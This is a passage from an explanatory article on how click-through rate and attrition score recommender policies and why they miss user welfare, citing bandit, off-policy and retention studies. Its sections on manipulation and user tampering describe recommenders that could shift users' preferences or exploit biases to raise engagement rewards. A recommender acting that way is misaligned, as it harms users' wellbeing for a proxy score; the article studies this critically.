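# Attrition and click-through rate as measures of recommender policies, and what they miss about user welfare

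## How recommender policies are scored, and what user welfare means

A recommender system chooses which items to show a person from a collection too large to look through, such as news articles, videos, products or posts. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose, given what it has recorded about the user. Companies compare policies largely by what users do, often using click-through rate and attrition. Click-through rate (CTR) is clicks divided by recommendations shown. Attrition, or churn, is users leaving the service, and the attrition rate is the share who leave within a stated period. Both rates are easy to compute from the service's existing logs, but neither directly measures user welfare, meaning how well a person's life goes as a result of using the service.

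### One news feed, ten users

*A Contextual-Bandit Approach to Personalized News Article Recommendation* (Li, Chu and colleagues, 2010) describes about the simplest working case, a module on Yahoo's front page. When a visitor arrives, the program takes in a description of the visitor and of the available articles, picks an article, and records a payoff of 1 for a click or 0 for no click. It then updates its estimates and picks again. An article's expected payoff is therefore its click-through rate (CTR). The program gets no information about the articles it did not show, so it has to try some that look inferior to find out whether they are. On a log of more than 33 million events, a method that used visitors' characteristics gained 12.5% more clicks than a standard one that ignored them.

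Now suppose that a feed like this has ten users and offers each of them one session a week for four weeks, with ten articles in a session. (The figures are invented.)

| User | Sessions attended | Articles shown | Clicks | User's own CTR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 40 | 16 | 40% |
| B | 4 | 40 | 10 | 25% |
| C | 4 | 40 | 8 | 20% |
| D | 4 | 40 | 6 | 15% |
| E | 4 | 40 | 4 | 10% |
| F | 4 | 40 | 2 | 5% |
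| G | 4 | 40 | 0 | 0% |
| H | 2, then gone | 20 | 1 | 5% |
| I | 1, then gone | 10 | 1 | 10% |
| J | 1, then gone | 10 | 0 | 0% |

The feed showed 320 articles and received 48 clicks, a CTR of 15%. Averaging the ten users' own rates gives 13%, because user A, who made a third of the clicks, then has a tenth of the weight. *Monte Carlo Power Analysis for Small-System A/B Trials* (Ekstrand, Kluver and colleagues, 2026) uses the per-user average for a research newsletter of personalised news, along with the probability that a user clicks at least one article in an issue. Most of the newsletters get no clicks, and many subscribers, like user G, never click.

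Three of the ten users left, so attrition over the four weeks is 30% and retention, its complement, is 70%. Over the first two weeks, attrition is 20%. People rarely announce that they are leaving, so a service usually infers it from their absence. User H, for example, may come back in week five.

### Training, simulation and live tests

In the Yahoo module the click is also the reward, the quantity that the learning program tries to increase. Each choice there stands alone. Reinforcement learning, a family of methods for learning by trial and error, treats the choices as a sequence in which one affects the next. Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, set out its parts for a media feed:

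- The state is what the system has recorded so far, for example the user's clicks in each news category over the last hour, six hours and day.
- The action is the article, or bundle of articles, that the system recommends.
- The reward is a number computed from engagement, such as a click or a like.
- The transition function gives the probability of each possible next state, given the present state and the action.
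- The discount factor γ, usually between 0 and 1, fixes how much later rewards count against immediate ones.

The learner looks for the policy with the highest expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where r₀ is the reward now and r₁ is the reward one step later. If γ is 0, only the next click matters, and the problem is the same as in the Yahoo module. When γ is near 1, rewards many steps ahead still count, so an article that gets no click today can be the better choice if it makes enough later clicks more likely.

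Attrition affects this sum even when the reward doesn't explicitly include it. In *RecoMind* (2025), a framework for training recommenders over whole sessions, the sequence ends when the user exits the platform, so no further rewards are added. Suppose there is no discounting (γ = 1) and each click has a reward of 1. A policy with a CTR of 20% whose users leave after ten recommendations gets a total reward of 2 per user, while one with a CTR of 12% whose users stay for twenty-five gets 3, so the learner will favour the policy with the lower CTR.

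The recorded state leaves out a lot about the user. Kasirzadeh and Evans imagine two students, Alice and Bob, who have each clicked on the same three articles about student politics. Alice cares about politics, while Bob clicked because his friends were in the cover photos. Their recorded states are identical, yet Alice is more likely to click on an article about federal politics. Her interest is a latent state, a feature of the user that the recommender cannot observe directly. Beliefs and satisfaction are also latent. Latent states can change, because what people read may alter what they care about. A preference shift is a change in wants or beliefs that the recommendations cause.

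Designers may test a policy on simulated users before deploying it, and report the resulting CTR or retention. Logs record how people responded to what an old policy displayed, but they provide little evidence of how people would have responded to something else over several months. *RecSim NG* (Mladenov, Hsu and colleagues, 2021) presents a simulation toolkit built at Google partly for this reason. A programmer can give each simulated user a level of satisfaction or frustration that the recommender can't see. The experimenter can then read that level directly alongside the CTR, which no one can do with a live user.

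Simulated results depend heavily on the model of the user. *UserArena* (Zhao, Tang and colleagues, 2026) ran one pair of ranking policies through eight simulators and compared the results with a live test on a large Asian shopping platform. All eight simulators gave the higher CTR to the policy that won the live test, but the simulated difference between the two policies ranged from 0.004 to 2.154 times the real one. The closest estimate, 0.713 times the real difference, came from a simulator that the team had trained for the purpose.

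The live test in that comparison was an A/B test, which randomly assigns users to two versions of a system and compares the results. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, so a difference too large for chance to explain can be attributed to the version. A/B tests often measure CTR. *Building a User Foundation Model for the Open Web* (2026) reports a seven-day test, with traffic split evenly, in which a new advertisement ranker raised CTR by 2.13%. Effects on retention can be much smaller. The Pinterest test in *Save, Revisit, Retain* (2025) ran for two months with about 12 million users in each group, and the number of active users rose by 0.10%.

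*Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports the conclusions of a workshop with experimenters from 15 platforms. Platforms with over 10 million monthly users run from 10,000 to more than 100,000 of these tests a year, and a typical test lasts between three days and three months. The companies want to know about effects over a longer period. The workshop's standard problem was to use seven days of clicks, likes and return visits to predict how a change in ranking will affect daily active users six months later.

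The seven-day figures in this exercise are proxies, measured in place of a business outcome that is harder to observe. Reading them as evidence that users are better off is a further inference, which an A/B test on clicks and visits does not check. Uğurel and Yabe (2026) object to this inference in *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* because standard measures such as CTR treat behaviour as the ground truth for satisfaction.

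### Three accounts of welfare

A proxy for welfare would have to track what makes a life go well for the person living it. Philosophers disagree about what that is, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* sorts their answers into three groups.

Hedonism holds that welfare is the balance of pleasure over pain. In Jeremy Bentham's version, longer and more intense experiences count for more. On this view, a feed's effect on welfare depends on how people feel while they use it and afterwards. The best-known objection is Robert Nozick's thought experiment about an experience machine, which could make you feel you were doing anything you liked, such as writing a great novel, when you weren't. Many people would refuse to plug in, which suggests that they care about more than how things feel.

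Desire theories hold that a life goes well to the extent that the person gets what they want. Clicks seem to fit this view of welfare best, since a click is a choice and economists adopted the view partly because choices reveal preferences. Derek Parfit's example of a drug shows the problem with simply counting satisfied desires. The drug gives no pleasure, but taking it creates a strong desire for more every morning. Going without brings suffering, but the supply is free and endless. Someone who starts taking the drug satisfies a strong desire every day, so a simple count implies that their life has improved, which almost no one would accept. Desire theorists therefore give priority to desires about the shape of one's life as a whole, or to the desires a person would have if fully informed. Both revisions can be summarized as "what people want on reflection." A recommender policy could in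 principle act like the drug, by creating a want and then scoring well for satisfying it.

Objective list theories hold that some things are good for people whether or not they enjoy or want them. Knowledge and friendship are the usual examples, and health, with the sleep it depends on, is an obvious candidate. The standard objection is that these theories are elitist. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024), which uses the same three families of theories to guide technology design, asks who gets to write the list and whether anyone may disregard a person's preferences because they don't match it. One reply to this objection is to put autonomy on the list.

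On any of these accounts, "better off" needs a comparison. Uğurel and Yabe compare a recommendation with the user's next-best alternative, often called the outside option. They study outings, where the benefit of an activity has to be weighed against the travel it requires. A highly rated restaurant across town may suit someone's taste and still leave them worse off than the café round the corner. With a feed, the user mainly gives up time. No one can observe what the same person would have experienced without the recommendation, which is why Uğurel and Yabe test their proposals on simulated travellers. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (2022) calls long-term wellbeing a major open problem for the field, including how to define it in a given context and measure it in a running service.

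Suppose a user opens the feed at 11 p.m., intending to stop at midnight, but stays until 3 a.m. and clicks on 60 of the 200 articles shown. The last hours were dull and the next day is miserable, so the night was a loss in terms of feeling. It was also a loss by reflective desire, because the user wanted to be asleep by midnight and still wishes at breakfast that this had happened. The user lost three hours of sleep, so the night was also bad by any list of goods that includes health. The log records 60 clicks, a CTR of 30% (twice that of the ten-user feed above), and a return visit the following evening. Judged by the log, the night went well, even though it was a loss on all three accounts of welfare.

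The accounts disagree when someone stays up for a different reason. A person who follows an election count until 3 a.m., enjoys it and would gladly do it again has lost the same sleep as on the dull night, but only the objective list counts that loss against the night. The logs of the two nights could be identical. How often real sessions resemble each one is an empirical question, and click data alone are not enough to answer it.

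### Manipulation

A user can be worse off without being manipulated, so manipulation needs its own definition. A workable definition is influence that bypasses a person's reflective choice or fails to respect it, which is close to the wording the legal scholar Cass Sunstein prefers in the Harvard Gazette's *‘Lately, my algorithm is trash’*. Sunstein says that manipulators exploit people's lack of information or their biases, such as a focus on the short term, and that recommendation algorithms sometimes do this. He also likes recommendation algorithms and thinks personalisation is often highly beneficial.

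There is no agreed definition of manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) groups the candidates into influence that bypasses reason, trickery, and pressure short of coercion, and finds problems with each. If manipulation has to be hidden, nagging does not count, because its target will almost certainly notice it. If any non-rational influence counts, so does a graphic warning about smoking, which seems wrong. The trickery account does not cover peer pressure, and the pressure account does not cover a lie told without pressure.

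It is also unclear what would count as a manipulator's purpose in software. In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) separate four elements of manipulation: incentive, intent, covertness and harm. A system has an incentive to influence people if doing so raises its reward in training, though it may never act on that incentive if it has too little data or training time. It has intent if its behaviour can be understood as planning towards an objective, but they make no claim about whether it has a mind. They think covertness is probably required, though nagging is a difficult case because it is done openly. They leave open whether manipulation must be harmful. For example, making organ donation the default raises registrations through inertia, and some people would call that manipulation and still approve of it.

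Preference shift, manipulation and harm can therefore each occur without the others. If a person asks a recommender to get them more interested in mathematics and it succeeds, it has changed their preferences with their consent. The 3 a.m. user may have been reading a plain list of the newest articles, with no policy steering their choices.

### Rewarding harm and failing to register it

A metric rewards harm when what hurts the user raises the policy's score, misses harm when it leaves the score unchanged, and penalises harm when it lowers the score. The dull night until 3 a.m. includes all three. Suppose that by midnight the feed had shown 50 articles and the user had clicked on 20, a CTR of 40%. The next three hours added 150 articles and 40 clicks. Total clicks tripled, so a learner rewarded for each click scores higher because of the lost sleep. CTR fell to 30%, so a designer comparing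 rates sees a slightly worse session. Neither number reflects the wretched day that followed, and the attrition rate will reflect it only if the user gives up the service within the measurement period.

Training on a metric that rewards a harm pushes the policy towards causing it, and a more capable learner will do so more reliably. If the metric does not register the harm, training on it creates no such pressure, but the harm can still arise as a by-product, and an A/B test scored on that metric will not detect it. Changing the reward may remove the pressure towards a rewarded harm, but the only way to address an unregistered one is to measure something else.

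Which policy scores better can also depend on how long the experiment runs. Sigerson and colleagues recount a Facebook experiment that gave a random group of users a ranking with fewer quality safeguards. Removing the terms aimed at clickbait and at pages built to carry advertisements had the largest effect. After one month these users were more active by most measures, with impressions up about 0.4%, but after two years they were less active than other users. The workshop's participants thought such reversals were rare, with changes to content quality among the exceptions.

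## What click-through rate measures

Reversals like the one at Facebook would matter less if companies could run every experiment for two years. Most experiments last two weeks or less, according to figures from 13 organisations that Sigerson and colleagues cite, so designers need a signal that arrives within days. Clicks arrive within seconds and cost almost nothing to collect. Each click is also tied to a particular item, whereas a user who leaves in March may be reacting to anything they have seen since January.

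Users give explicit opinions far less often than they click. Haddad, Bareket and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Usage and Engagement in AI-Powered Scientific Research Tools*, analysed logs from Asta, an Allen Institute for AI service that finds papers and writes literature summaries. Users gave a thumbs up or down to fewer than 2% of its reports, but clicked a link in at least 15% of the lists of papers it returned.

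Clicks also suit short tests because there are so many of them. By a common rule of thumb, a test needs about 16p(1 − p)/d² observations in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a change of size d in a rate p. Detecting a rise in CTR from 10% to 10.2% therefore takes 360,000 recommendations per group, or 36,000 users who each see ten recommended articles. The real requirement is somewhat higher because clicks by the same person are correlated. Detecting a rise in monthly retention from 90% to 90.1% takes 1.44 million users per group and a month's wait. These changes are similar in relative size to those in the advertisement and Pinterest tests.

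In *Learning Metrics that Maximise Power for Accelerated A/B-Tests*, Jeunen (2024) used past experiments at two social media apps to build metrics from short-term signals. The new metrics could match the statistical power of the long-term metric with as little as 12% of the sample. Data from Netflix fit the workshop's view that reversals are rare. In 200 tests that Sigerson and colleagues cite, the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months 95% of the time. However, that comparison used an early reading of the long-term metric itself, so it is better evidence for running short tests than for relying on clicks.

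### Estimating a new policy's CTR from old logs

Even a short test exposes real people to a policy that may be bad. Designers therefore often estimate a new policy's CTR beforehand, from logs that the old policy produced. The standard method is inverse propensity weighting. An item's propensity is the probability that the old policy would show it to a given visitor, and the method counts each logged click more heavily if the new policy would show that item more often than the old one did:

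estimated CTR = (1/n) × Σ [π(aᵢ | xᵢ) / π₀(aᵢ | xᵢ)] × rᵢ

Here n is the number of logged recommendations, xᵢ describes the visitor, aᵢ is the item the visitor saw, and rᵢ is 1 for a click and 0 otherwise. The new policy shows that item with probability π, and the old policy showed it with probability π₀.

Suppose that all visitors look alike to the recommender and that the log contains 1,000 recommendations of two articles.

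| Article | Times shown | Clicks | Old probability | New probability | Weight | Weighted clicks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 800 | 80 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.375 | 30 |
| B | 200 | 40 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 3.5 | 140 |

The old policy's CTR was 12%. The weighted clicks add up to 170, so the new policy's estimated CTR is 17%. In this simple case, a weighted average of the two articles' CTRs gives the same answer, 0.3 × 10% + 0.7 × 20% = 17%. The weighted-click formula is useful when the probabilities differ from one visitor to the next.

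The estimate fails if the new policy would show articles that the old one never showed. Suppose the new policy gives A 30% of the slots, B 50%, and a third article, C, the remaining 20%. If people would click on C 30% of the time, the new policy's true CTR is 19%. The log contains no clicks on C, so the formula gives 13%. In *Off-Policy Evaluation for Ranking Policies under Deterministic Logging Policies*, Tanaka, Muroi and colleagues (2026) prove that the error is always in this direction, because the estimate leaves out the clicks that unseen items would have received.

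An item that the old policy rarely showed causes a different problem, because each click on it gets a large weight. If B had appeared in 10 of the 1,000 recommendations, its weight would be 70, and every click on it would move the estimate by seven percentage points. A single click could then decide which policy looked better. Designers can cap the weights or combine them with a model of how users behave, but *Confounding is a Pervasive Problem in Real World Recommender Systems* (2025) notes that such variants typically trade variance against bias.

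Real feeds make both problems worse because they show ordered lists. Ten articles can appear in more than 3.6 million orders, and the chance that the old policy produced exactly the list the new one would choose is often negligible. Many large services also use deterministic policies, which always show the same list to the same kind of visitor. Tanaka and colleagues avoid this problem by weighting by the probability that users click each item, which is positive for most items on the page. Their method can estimate what follows a click, such as purchases, but it requires a model of the click probabilities, so it can't provide independent evidence about CTR. *Breaking Determinism* (2025) points out that losing ads in advertising auctions have a propensity of zero, so the standard estimators can't be used to estimate how people would have responded to them.

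The most dependable remedy is to show some items at random. *Unbiased Offline Evaluation of Contextual-bandit-based News Article Recommendation Algorithms* (Li, Chu and colleagues, 2010) describes doing this on Yahoo's front page. For ten days in November 2009, the researchers showed articles chosen at random from about 20 at a time and recorded about 40 million events. To evaluate another policy, they replayed the log and kept only the events in which that policy would have picked the same article, or about one in 20. The CTR in those events was very close to the policy's live CTR on each day.

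To get that match, Li and colleagues had to correct for repetition by counting consecutive views of one article as a single view. Visitors to the live version often saw the same winning article several times, and people are probably less likely to click on an article they have already passed over. The basic formula leaves out such effects because it treats each recommendation as independent of earlier ones. It also can't detect a policy that would raise clicks over several months by changing its users.

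### Headlines, positions and popularity counts

Even a perfect estimate of CTR describes a choice people make before they read the article. At that point they can see a headline, perhaps a picture, and the item's place on the page, and the click reflects how appealing those were. Clickbait attracts clicks with a title that promises more than the content delivers.

*Controlled Personalization in Legacy Media Online Services* (Holzleitner, Leitner and colleagues, 2026) reviews several tests from the news industry. In data from Japan's most popular news app, low-quality articles often had a high CTR, but people were less likely to read them to the end. When the app restricted some users' recommendations to high-quality articles, sales from the advertisements between articles rose, so ranking by article clicks alone would have worked against the company as well as its readers.

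Two other influences on clicks have nothing to do with the article. D'Ignazi, Starnini and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Choice Model of News Selection*, separated them by randomising both. They showed American participants a list of ten articles on each of four political topics and asked them to open one from each list. The ten articles covered the same event from different political positions. The order was random for everyone, and 204 of the 370 participants also saw random numbers of likes and shares beside the headlines. From these participants' 816 choices, they fitted a model in which the probability of choosing an article is proportional to

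exp(political match + β × places above the bottom + γ × log of the displayed count).

They then used the model to predict what would happen if two articles in a list swapped places or swapped counts. The ranges below cover the middle half of the lists.

| Change to one article | Predicted chance of a click before | Predicted chance after |
|---|---|---|
| From bottom of the list to top | 3.5–7.7% | 9.2–18.9% |
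| From lowest counts to highest | 3.9–8.4% | 12.5–24.4% |

The raw choices are consistent with the model. Top articles received 17.8% of clicks and bottom ones 7.8%. Articles with the most displayed likes received 21% and those with the fewest 7.2%. Choosing at random would give each article 10%.

The experiment by D'Ignazi and colleagues shows that identical articles can have very different click-through rates. The size of the popularity effect may not carry over to a real feed, because the researchers stretched the counts to make the differences obvious. Participants also had to choose one article from every list, so the experiment measured which article people open, not whether they open any.

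An A/B test of two ranking policies is fairly safe from the position effect, since both lists have a top slot. The effect is a problem when designers compare individual articles by raw CTR or train a policy on it. An article at the top gets extra clicks because of its position, and those clicks then count in favour of keeping it there. Displayed counts can produce a similar loop among users.

Clicks can also move from one part of a page to another. Holzleitner and colleagues describe a 2010 Google News test in which a new method raised CTR on the recommended items by 30% but did not raise CTR for the whole home page. The recommendations had apparently drawn clicks away from the other sections. People visited the site 14% more often, so the change may still have been an improvement, but the 30% rise is a poor measure of how large it was.

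### When people see less

CTR is a ratio, so it rises if clicks go up or the number of items shown goes down. Holzleitner and colleagues' experiment at Aftenposten, a Norwegian newspaper, is a clear case of the second. It ran for 34 days in the winter of 2023–24 with about 58,000 subscribers. Half saw the usual ranking of automatically placed articles, based on popularity, recency and past performance. For the other half, a prediction of each reader's interests made up 20% of the ranking score.

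| Measure | Usual ranking | Personalised ranking | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTR | 52.4% | 60.1% | +14.6% |
| Articles seen per user | 22.46 | 19.83 | −11.7% |
| Clicks per user | 11.79 | 11.92 | +1.2% |
| Cancelled clicks | 1.5% | 1.5% | none |
| Seconds spent per click | 103.4 | 105.1 | +1.7% |

(The CTRs are unusually high partly because the analysis left out articles that nobody clicked and readers who clicked on nothing.)

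If clicks per user had not changed, the fall in articles seen would still have raised CTR by about 13%. Nearly all of the improvement therefore came from people scrolling past fewer articles. A company that earns money from each item shown might count that as a loss, but it may well be good for readers, who found slightly more to read with less searching. The number of articles seen fell most among the most active readers, who had been scrolling the furthest.

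A less favourable explanation is that personalised headlines attracted more clicks to articles that disappointed readers. One check on this is the share of cancelled clicks, which Holzleitner and colleagues defined as those where the reader stayed for five seconds or less, or got through less than 10% of the article. That share did not change, and readers spent slightly longer on each article, so the results show no sign of clickbait. They can't establish that subscribers were better informed or more satisfied. Holzleitner and colleagues did not measure churn, which would have needed a longer test, and they warn that relying on CTR alone can mislead.

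More activity can also be a sign of failure. Sigerson and colleagues mention an experiment in which Microsoft's search engine, Bing, deliberately gave some people less relevant results. Those people put more effort into rewording their searches, and over time they came back less often.

### When clicks go with quality

When someone is looking for a paper and follows a link to one that seems relevant, the click is still reasonable evidence that the list helped. Haddad and colleagues checked this with Asta's literature summaries, using a language model to judge their quality. Their CTR, the share of summaries from which the user followed at least one link, was 5.5% for high-quality summaries and 3.8% for low-quality ones. Users came back after 62.3% of the high-quality summaries and 54.7% of the low-quality ones. Among people who had already used the tools, following a link predicted a return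 at least as well as a thumbs up did.

These are correlations. A researcher with a pressing question may write a clearer query, get a better report, click more and return sooner, without any of these causing the others. The differences are also modest, and a language model's assessment of quality may not match a researcher's. Still, a policy that raised clicks by producing worse reports would go against the pattern in the data.

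Fewer clicks may be the better outcome when the page already provides what users need, and the same logs include a possible example. Between a user's first query and their fourth, link clicks in the paper finder fell by 24%, while users of the literature summaries clicked 27% more often to inspect the evidence behind a claim. Haddad and colleagues think experienced users of the paper finder were getting what they needed from the list itself, which briefly explains why each paper is relevant. A policy trained to raise CTR could reverse the decline in clicks by making those explanations less informative.

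### How creators respond to the ranking

Writers and video makers also adapt to whatever a policy favours. Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier (2024), in *Clickbait vs. Quality*, model this as a game. Each creator makes one item and chooses two amounts: q, its quality, and g, the tricks it uses to attract engagement, such as a sensational title. In the simplest version:

- the item costs the creator q + γg, where γ is at least 0 and less than 1, so tricks are cheaper than quality;
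- it generates engagement of q + g if a user consumes it;
- it is worth q − g/t + α to the user, where t is the user's tolerance for tricks and α is the value of an item with no effort of either kind.

Users refuse any item worth less to them than their outside option, which is worth 0. The platform shows each user the most engaging item they would accept, and a creator earns 1 when their item is chosen.

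If tricks are free (γ = 0) and every user has t = 1 and α = 1, a creator who spends nothing on quality can add tricks until g = 1. Engagement is 1, and the item is worth 0 to the user. More tricks would drive the user away, so a creator who wants more engagement than this has to offer higher quality. Raising q to 0.5 allows g = 1.5 and engagement of 2, but the item is still worth 0.5 − 1.5 + 1 = 0. Quality and tricks increase together, so users gain nothing from the extra quality.

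Now suppose the platform picks at random from the acceptable items. Effort no longer improves a creator's chances, so creators make items with no quality and no tricks, and each is worth 1 to the user. Immorlica and colleagues prove that whenever users are identical and α is positive, engagement ranking leaves them worse off than random recommendations do. When α is zero or negative, users get 0 under either policy.

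In the example with free tricks, no item is worth less to users than the outside option, so they accept every item and have no reason to leave. The tricks raise the engagement metric while taking away users' benefit, and attrition does not reflect the loss.

The result changes when users differ in their tolerance for tricks. With two levels of tolerance, ranking by engagement can be better or worse for users than choosing at random. In the examples that Immorlica and colleagues construct, it is better when the two levels are fairly close and worse when they are far apart. An item with just few enough tricks to keep the less tolerant users is worth more than 0 to the more tolerant users, so some users can keep part of the benefit of higher quality.

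Making tricks harder does not necessarily help. With identical users, the average quality of what they consume falls as γ rises, because creators still need tricks to compete and have less effort left for quality. Immorlica and colleagues suggest that publishing the ranking formula could therefore raise quality, by saving creators the effort of working out how to game it. But in the example above, tricks already took no effort, and users got no benefit from the quality they consumed.

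Ranking by engagement can even reduce engagement. If users' tolerances vary widely enough, each creator aims at a small group and has little reason to invest. Ranking by quality can then produce more total engagement, though a platform would need a way to observe quality.

The model assumes that people can judge an item before consuming it, but a misleading headline prevents this. It fits a regular user who has learned what to expect from a feed better than someone a title has just fooled. The supporting data are limited. Immorlica and colleagues used a survey in which 1,730 Twitter users rated tweets in their feeds by how angry each author seemed. Angrier tweets had more likes, as the model predicts if anger is a trick and likes measure quality, but the correlation was only 0.13 in the engagement-ranked feed. Likes are also a form of engagement, so anger may simply attract them. The model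 is better evidence that engagement ranking can hurt users than of how often it does.

### From clicks to viewing time

In 2011, YouTube's recommendation team was using machine learning to maximise clicks, according to Business Insider's *The 'terrifying' moment in 2012 when YouTube changed its entire philosophy*. View counts surged, but people often switched videos instead of finishing long ones. YouTube later explained that its search and suggestion features had favoured videos that attracted clicks, and that it now wanted to favour the ones people actually watched. It added viewing time to its recommendations in 2012 and later recalled that views immediately fell by 20%.

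Viewing time penalises a video that people abandon after a few seconds, which a count of clicks cannot do, but it does not distinguish time people are glad to have spent from time they regret. The same YouTube account acknowledges this, giving the example of staying up late watching random videos when one could have been learning a language. The dull night until 3 a.m. and the election night would have the same viewing time. The measure also favours longer videos, so a repair video that solves the problem in two minutes scores below one that takes ten.

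Immorlica and colleagues' model applies here almost unchanged. Creators can increase viewing time by adding substance, or by making a video hard to stop watching even after it is no longer worthwhile. By 2019, YouTube said it was also using likes, dislikes and surveys.

A short test of viewing time can also favour the wrong policy. Sigerson and colleagues report that YouTube once lowered the ranking of videos it classed as trashy or tabloid-style. After three weeks, viewing time was down by 0.5%, but after three months it was higher than among users who still had the old ranking.

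## What attrition measures, and who is left to be counted

In the Bing experiment, the fall in return visits was the only sign that the results were worse. People click on an article before reading it but decide whether to come back afterwards, so that decision can reflect a dull story, a wasted evening or a bad night's sleep. This is the main argument that attrition tracks welfare better than CTR does.

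### Hazards, return times and next-day visits

The ten-user feed lost 30% of its users in four weeks, but that figure doesn't show when they left. A hazard is the chance that a user who has stayed until a given period leaves during it. After the first session, 2 of the 10 users left, a hazard of 20%. After the second, 1 of the remaining 8 left (12.5%), and after the third, nobody did. Multiplying the chances of staying after each session gives the retention rate, 0.8 × 0.875 × 1 = 70%. If the hazard is the same in every period, the average stay is 1 divided by the hazard. A monthly hazard of 5% means an average stay of 20 months, and 4% means 25 months.

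To calculate a hazard, a service has to decide how long an absence must last before it counts as leaving. In their experiment on a job-matching service, Ute, Ichimura and Saito counted people as lost if they had logged in during the four weeks before the test but not during the four-week test itself. People who only took that month off were therefore also counted as lost.

Return time, the gap between the end of one session and the start of the next, does not require this decision, but it is unknown for people who have not come back yet. Statisticians call these return times censored, and *A Recurrent Neural Network Survival Model* (2018) explains why an average can't leave them out. Suppose three people return after one, two and three days, and a fourth has been away for ten days. The average for those who returned is 2 days. Counting the fourth person as a ten-day return gives 4 days, which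 is still too low because that absence isn't over. If everyone has the same chance of returning each day, the best estimate of that chance is the number of returns divided by the total days of waiting, 3/16, which implies an average of 5.3 days.

*Feedback Effect in User Interaction with Intelligent Assistants* (2023) applies this kind of analysis to single answers. It compares how likely people are to have come back after a helpful answer and after an unhelpful one, at every delay instead of at one cut-off.

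The quickest measure is next-day return, the share of one day's users who visit again the following day. Its results can differ sharply from those of the other two. Someone who opens an app every Saturday for ten years never churns but also never counts as a next-day return. A user who opens it every day for a month and then deletes it in disgust counts as a next-day return on every day but the last.

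### Slow, noisy and hard to credit

Many companies say they want retention. In *Reinforcing User Retention in a Billion Scale Short Video Recommender System*, Cai, Zuo and colleagues (2023) call it the ultimate goal of the Chinese video app Kuaishou and say that it reflects satisfaction. They also say it is hard to train on because events outside the app affect it, it varies with the day of the week and with how active a user already is, and the signal arrives hours or days after the recommendations.

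Xue, Hu and colleagues (2025) found in *AURO* that the average probability of returning the next day to a popular short-video app was about 70% one week and about 81% the next. The click rate was steadier, with a standard deviation of about 5% of its average. An A/B test removes most of the effect of this change in return rates because both groups are measured in the same week. A recommender that learns from one week's return visits and then serves people the next week doesn't have that protection.

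Even in A/B tests, the outcomes that companies care about most can be the hardest to measure. *The Noise Is the Signal* (2026) examines 262 past experiments on one platform. It estimates, for each of 70 metrics, how much of the variation in results between experiments came from real differences in effect rather than chance. The share was 76% for the median candidate proxy and 10% for the platform's main goal, the lowest of all. That goal was profit over the experiment and the following four weeks, so the figure may not carry over to retention. The proposed explanation is that companies choose slow, consequential goals, which short experiments measure poorly, and this would apply to retention too.

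It is also hard to tell which of hundreds of recommendations made a user leave, or whether the cause was something outside the app, such as a new job. Cai and colleagues compare this to Go, where it is hard to say which of a player's many moves won the game.

Companies can reduce these problems by using retention together with faster signals. Jeunen found that learned short-term metrics raised statistical power by up to 210% when experimenters used them alongside the long-term goal. *Blending Proxy Metrics with a North Star* (2026) shows that the goal should get more of the weight as an experiment grows, and all of it with unlimited users.

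### A model in which users leave for good

*Modeling Attrition in Recommender Systems with Departing Bandits* (Ben-Porat, Cohen and colleagues, 2022) studies a recommender that can lose its users permanently. A bandit, like the Yahoo module, is a program that learns by trying options. Each user belongs to a type that the recommender can't observe. The recommender suggests a category of article, and the user clicks with a probability that depends on both the type and the category. A user who clicks stays for another recommendation, but one who doesn't may leave. The recommender's score is the number of clicks it gets before the user leaves.

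In their worked example, users leave the first time they don't click. The click probabilities are:

| | Type X (40% of users) | Type Y (60% of users) |
|---|---|---|
| Category 1 | 50% | 28% |
| Category 2 | 40% | 39% |

If a user clicks each recommendation with probability p, the expected number of clicks before they leave is p/(1 − p). A policy that always recommends Category 1 therefore gets 1 click from the average Type X user and 0.389 from the average Type Y user, or 0.633 overall. Always recommending Category 2 gets 0.667 and 0.639, or 0.650 overall.

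The best policy is a third one, which recommends Category 2 until the seventh recommendation and Category 1 after that. It switches because Type X users are slightly more likely to click on Category 2, so each click is weak evidence that the user is Type X. This policy gains less than 0.0001 clicks per user over always choosing Category 2, but the total loss from using the simpler policy grows in proportion to the number of users. Ben-Porat and colleagues give a learning algorithm for two types and two categories whose total loss grows only roughly as the square root of the number of users.

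Experimenting is riskier in this model than in the Yahoo module, since a user may leave after a bad recommendation. The model also assumes that people leave only after a recommendation they did not click, so someone who clicked on everything would stay forever. This matters for welfare because the model cannot represent a person who clicks, regrets it and quits.

### Training on return time at Kuaishou

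Cai and colleagues' system learns from real return times. Its policy sets a weight between 0 and 4 for each of eight existing predictions of how a user will respond to a video, such as watching for a long time, liking it or commenting. The app then shows the six videos with the highest weighted totals. When the user comes back, the system receives the length of the absence, which it is trained to minimize. It discounts later absences by a factor of 0.95 per session but applies no discount within a session, because otherwise the absence at the end of a long session would hardly count.

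Each of the three difficulties has its own remedy. The learner divides the actual return time by a predicted one, which removes some of the outside variation. Highly active and less active users get separate policies, so that the highly active ones don't dominate. To cope with the delay, the training objective rewards engagement, such as viewing time and likes, as well as retention.

The live test compared this system with a standard method for searching for good weights. The differences grew for about 100 days, by which time they were:

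| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Times users opened the app | +0.450% |
| Daily active users | +0.2% |
| Next-day return | +0.053% |
| Return on the seventh day | +0.063% |

If about 80% of users normally return the next day, the third figure means that four or five more users in every 10,000 return. Cai and colleagues consider a 0.01% change in retention statistically significant for an app of this size.

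None of these figures measures whether the extra visits did people any good. Someone may return soon because they look forward to the next session or because they use the app compulsively. The objective gives the same reward in both cases, even if compulsive use is harmful.

### Matching job seekers to keep them

A policy that aims at retention can also help people whom an engagement objective neglects. In *Not All Matches Are Equally Valuable*, Ute, Ichimura and Saito (2026) tested one on Wantedly Visit, a job-matching service where recruiters see a ranked list of candidates and can invite them. The existing policy ranked candidates by the probability of a match, calculated as the chance that the recruiter would invite the candidate multiplied by the chance that the candidate would reply. It produced many matches, but they went largely to people who already had plenty. Candidates with very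 few recent matches were much more likely to leave, while further matches did little to retain those who had several.

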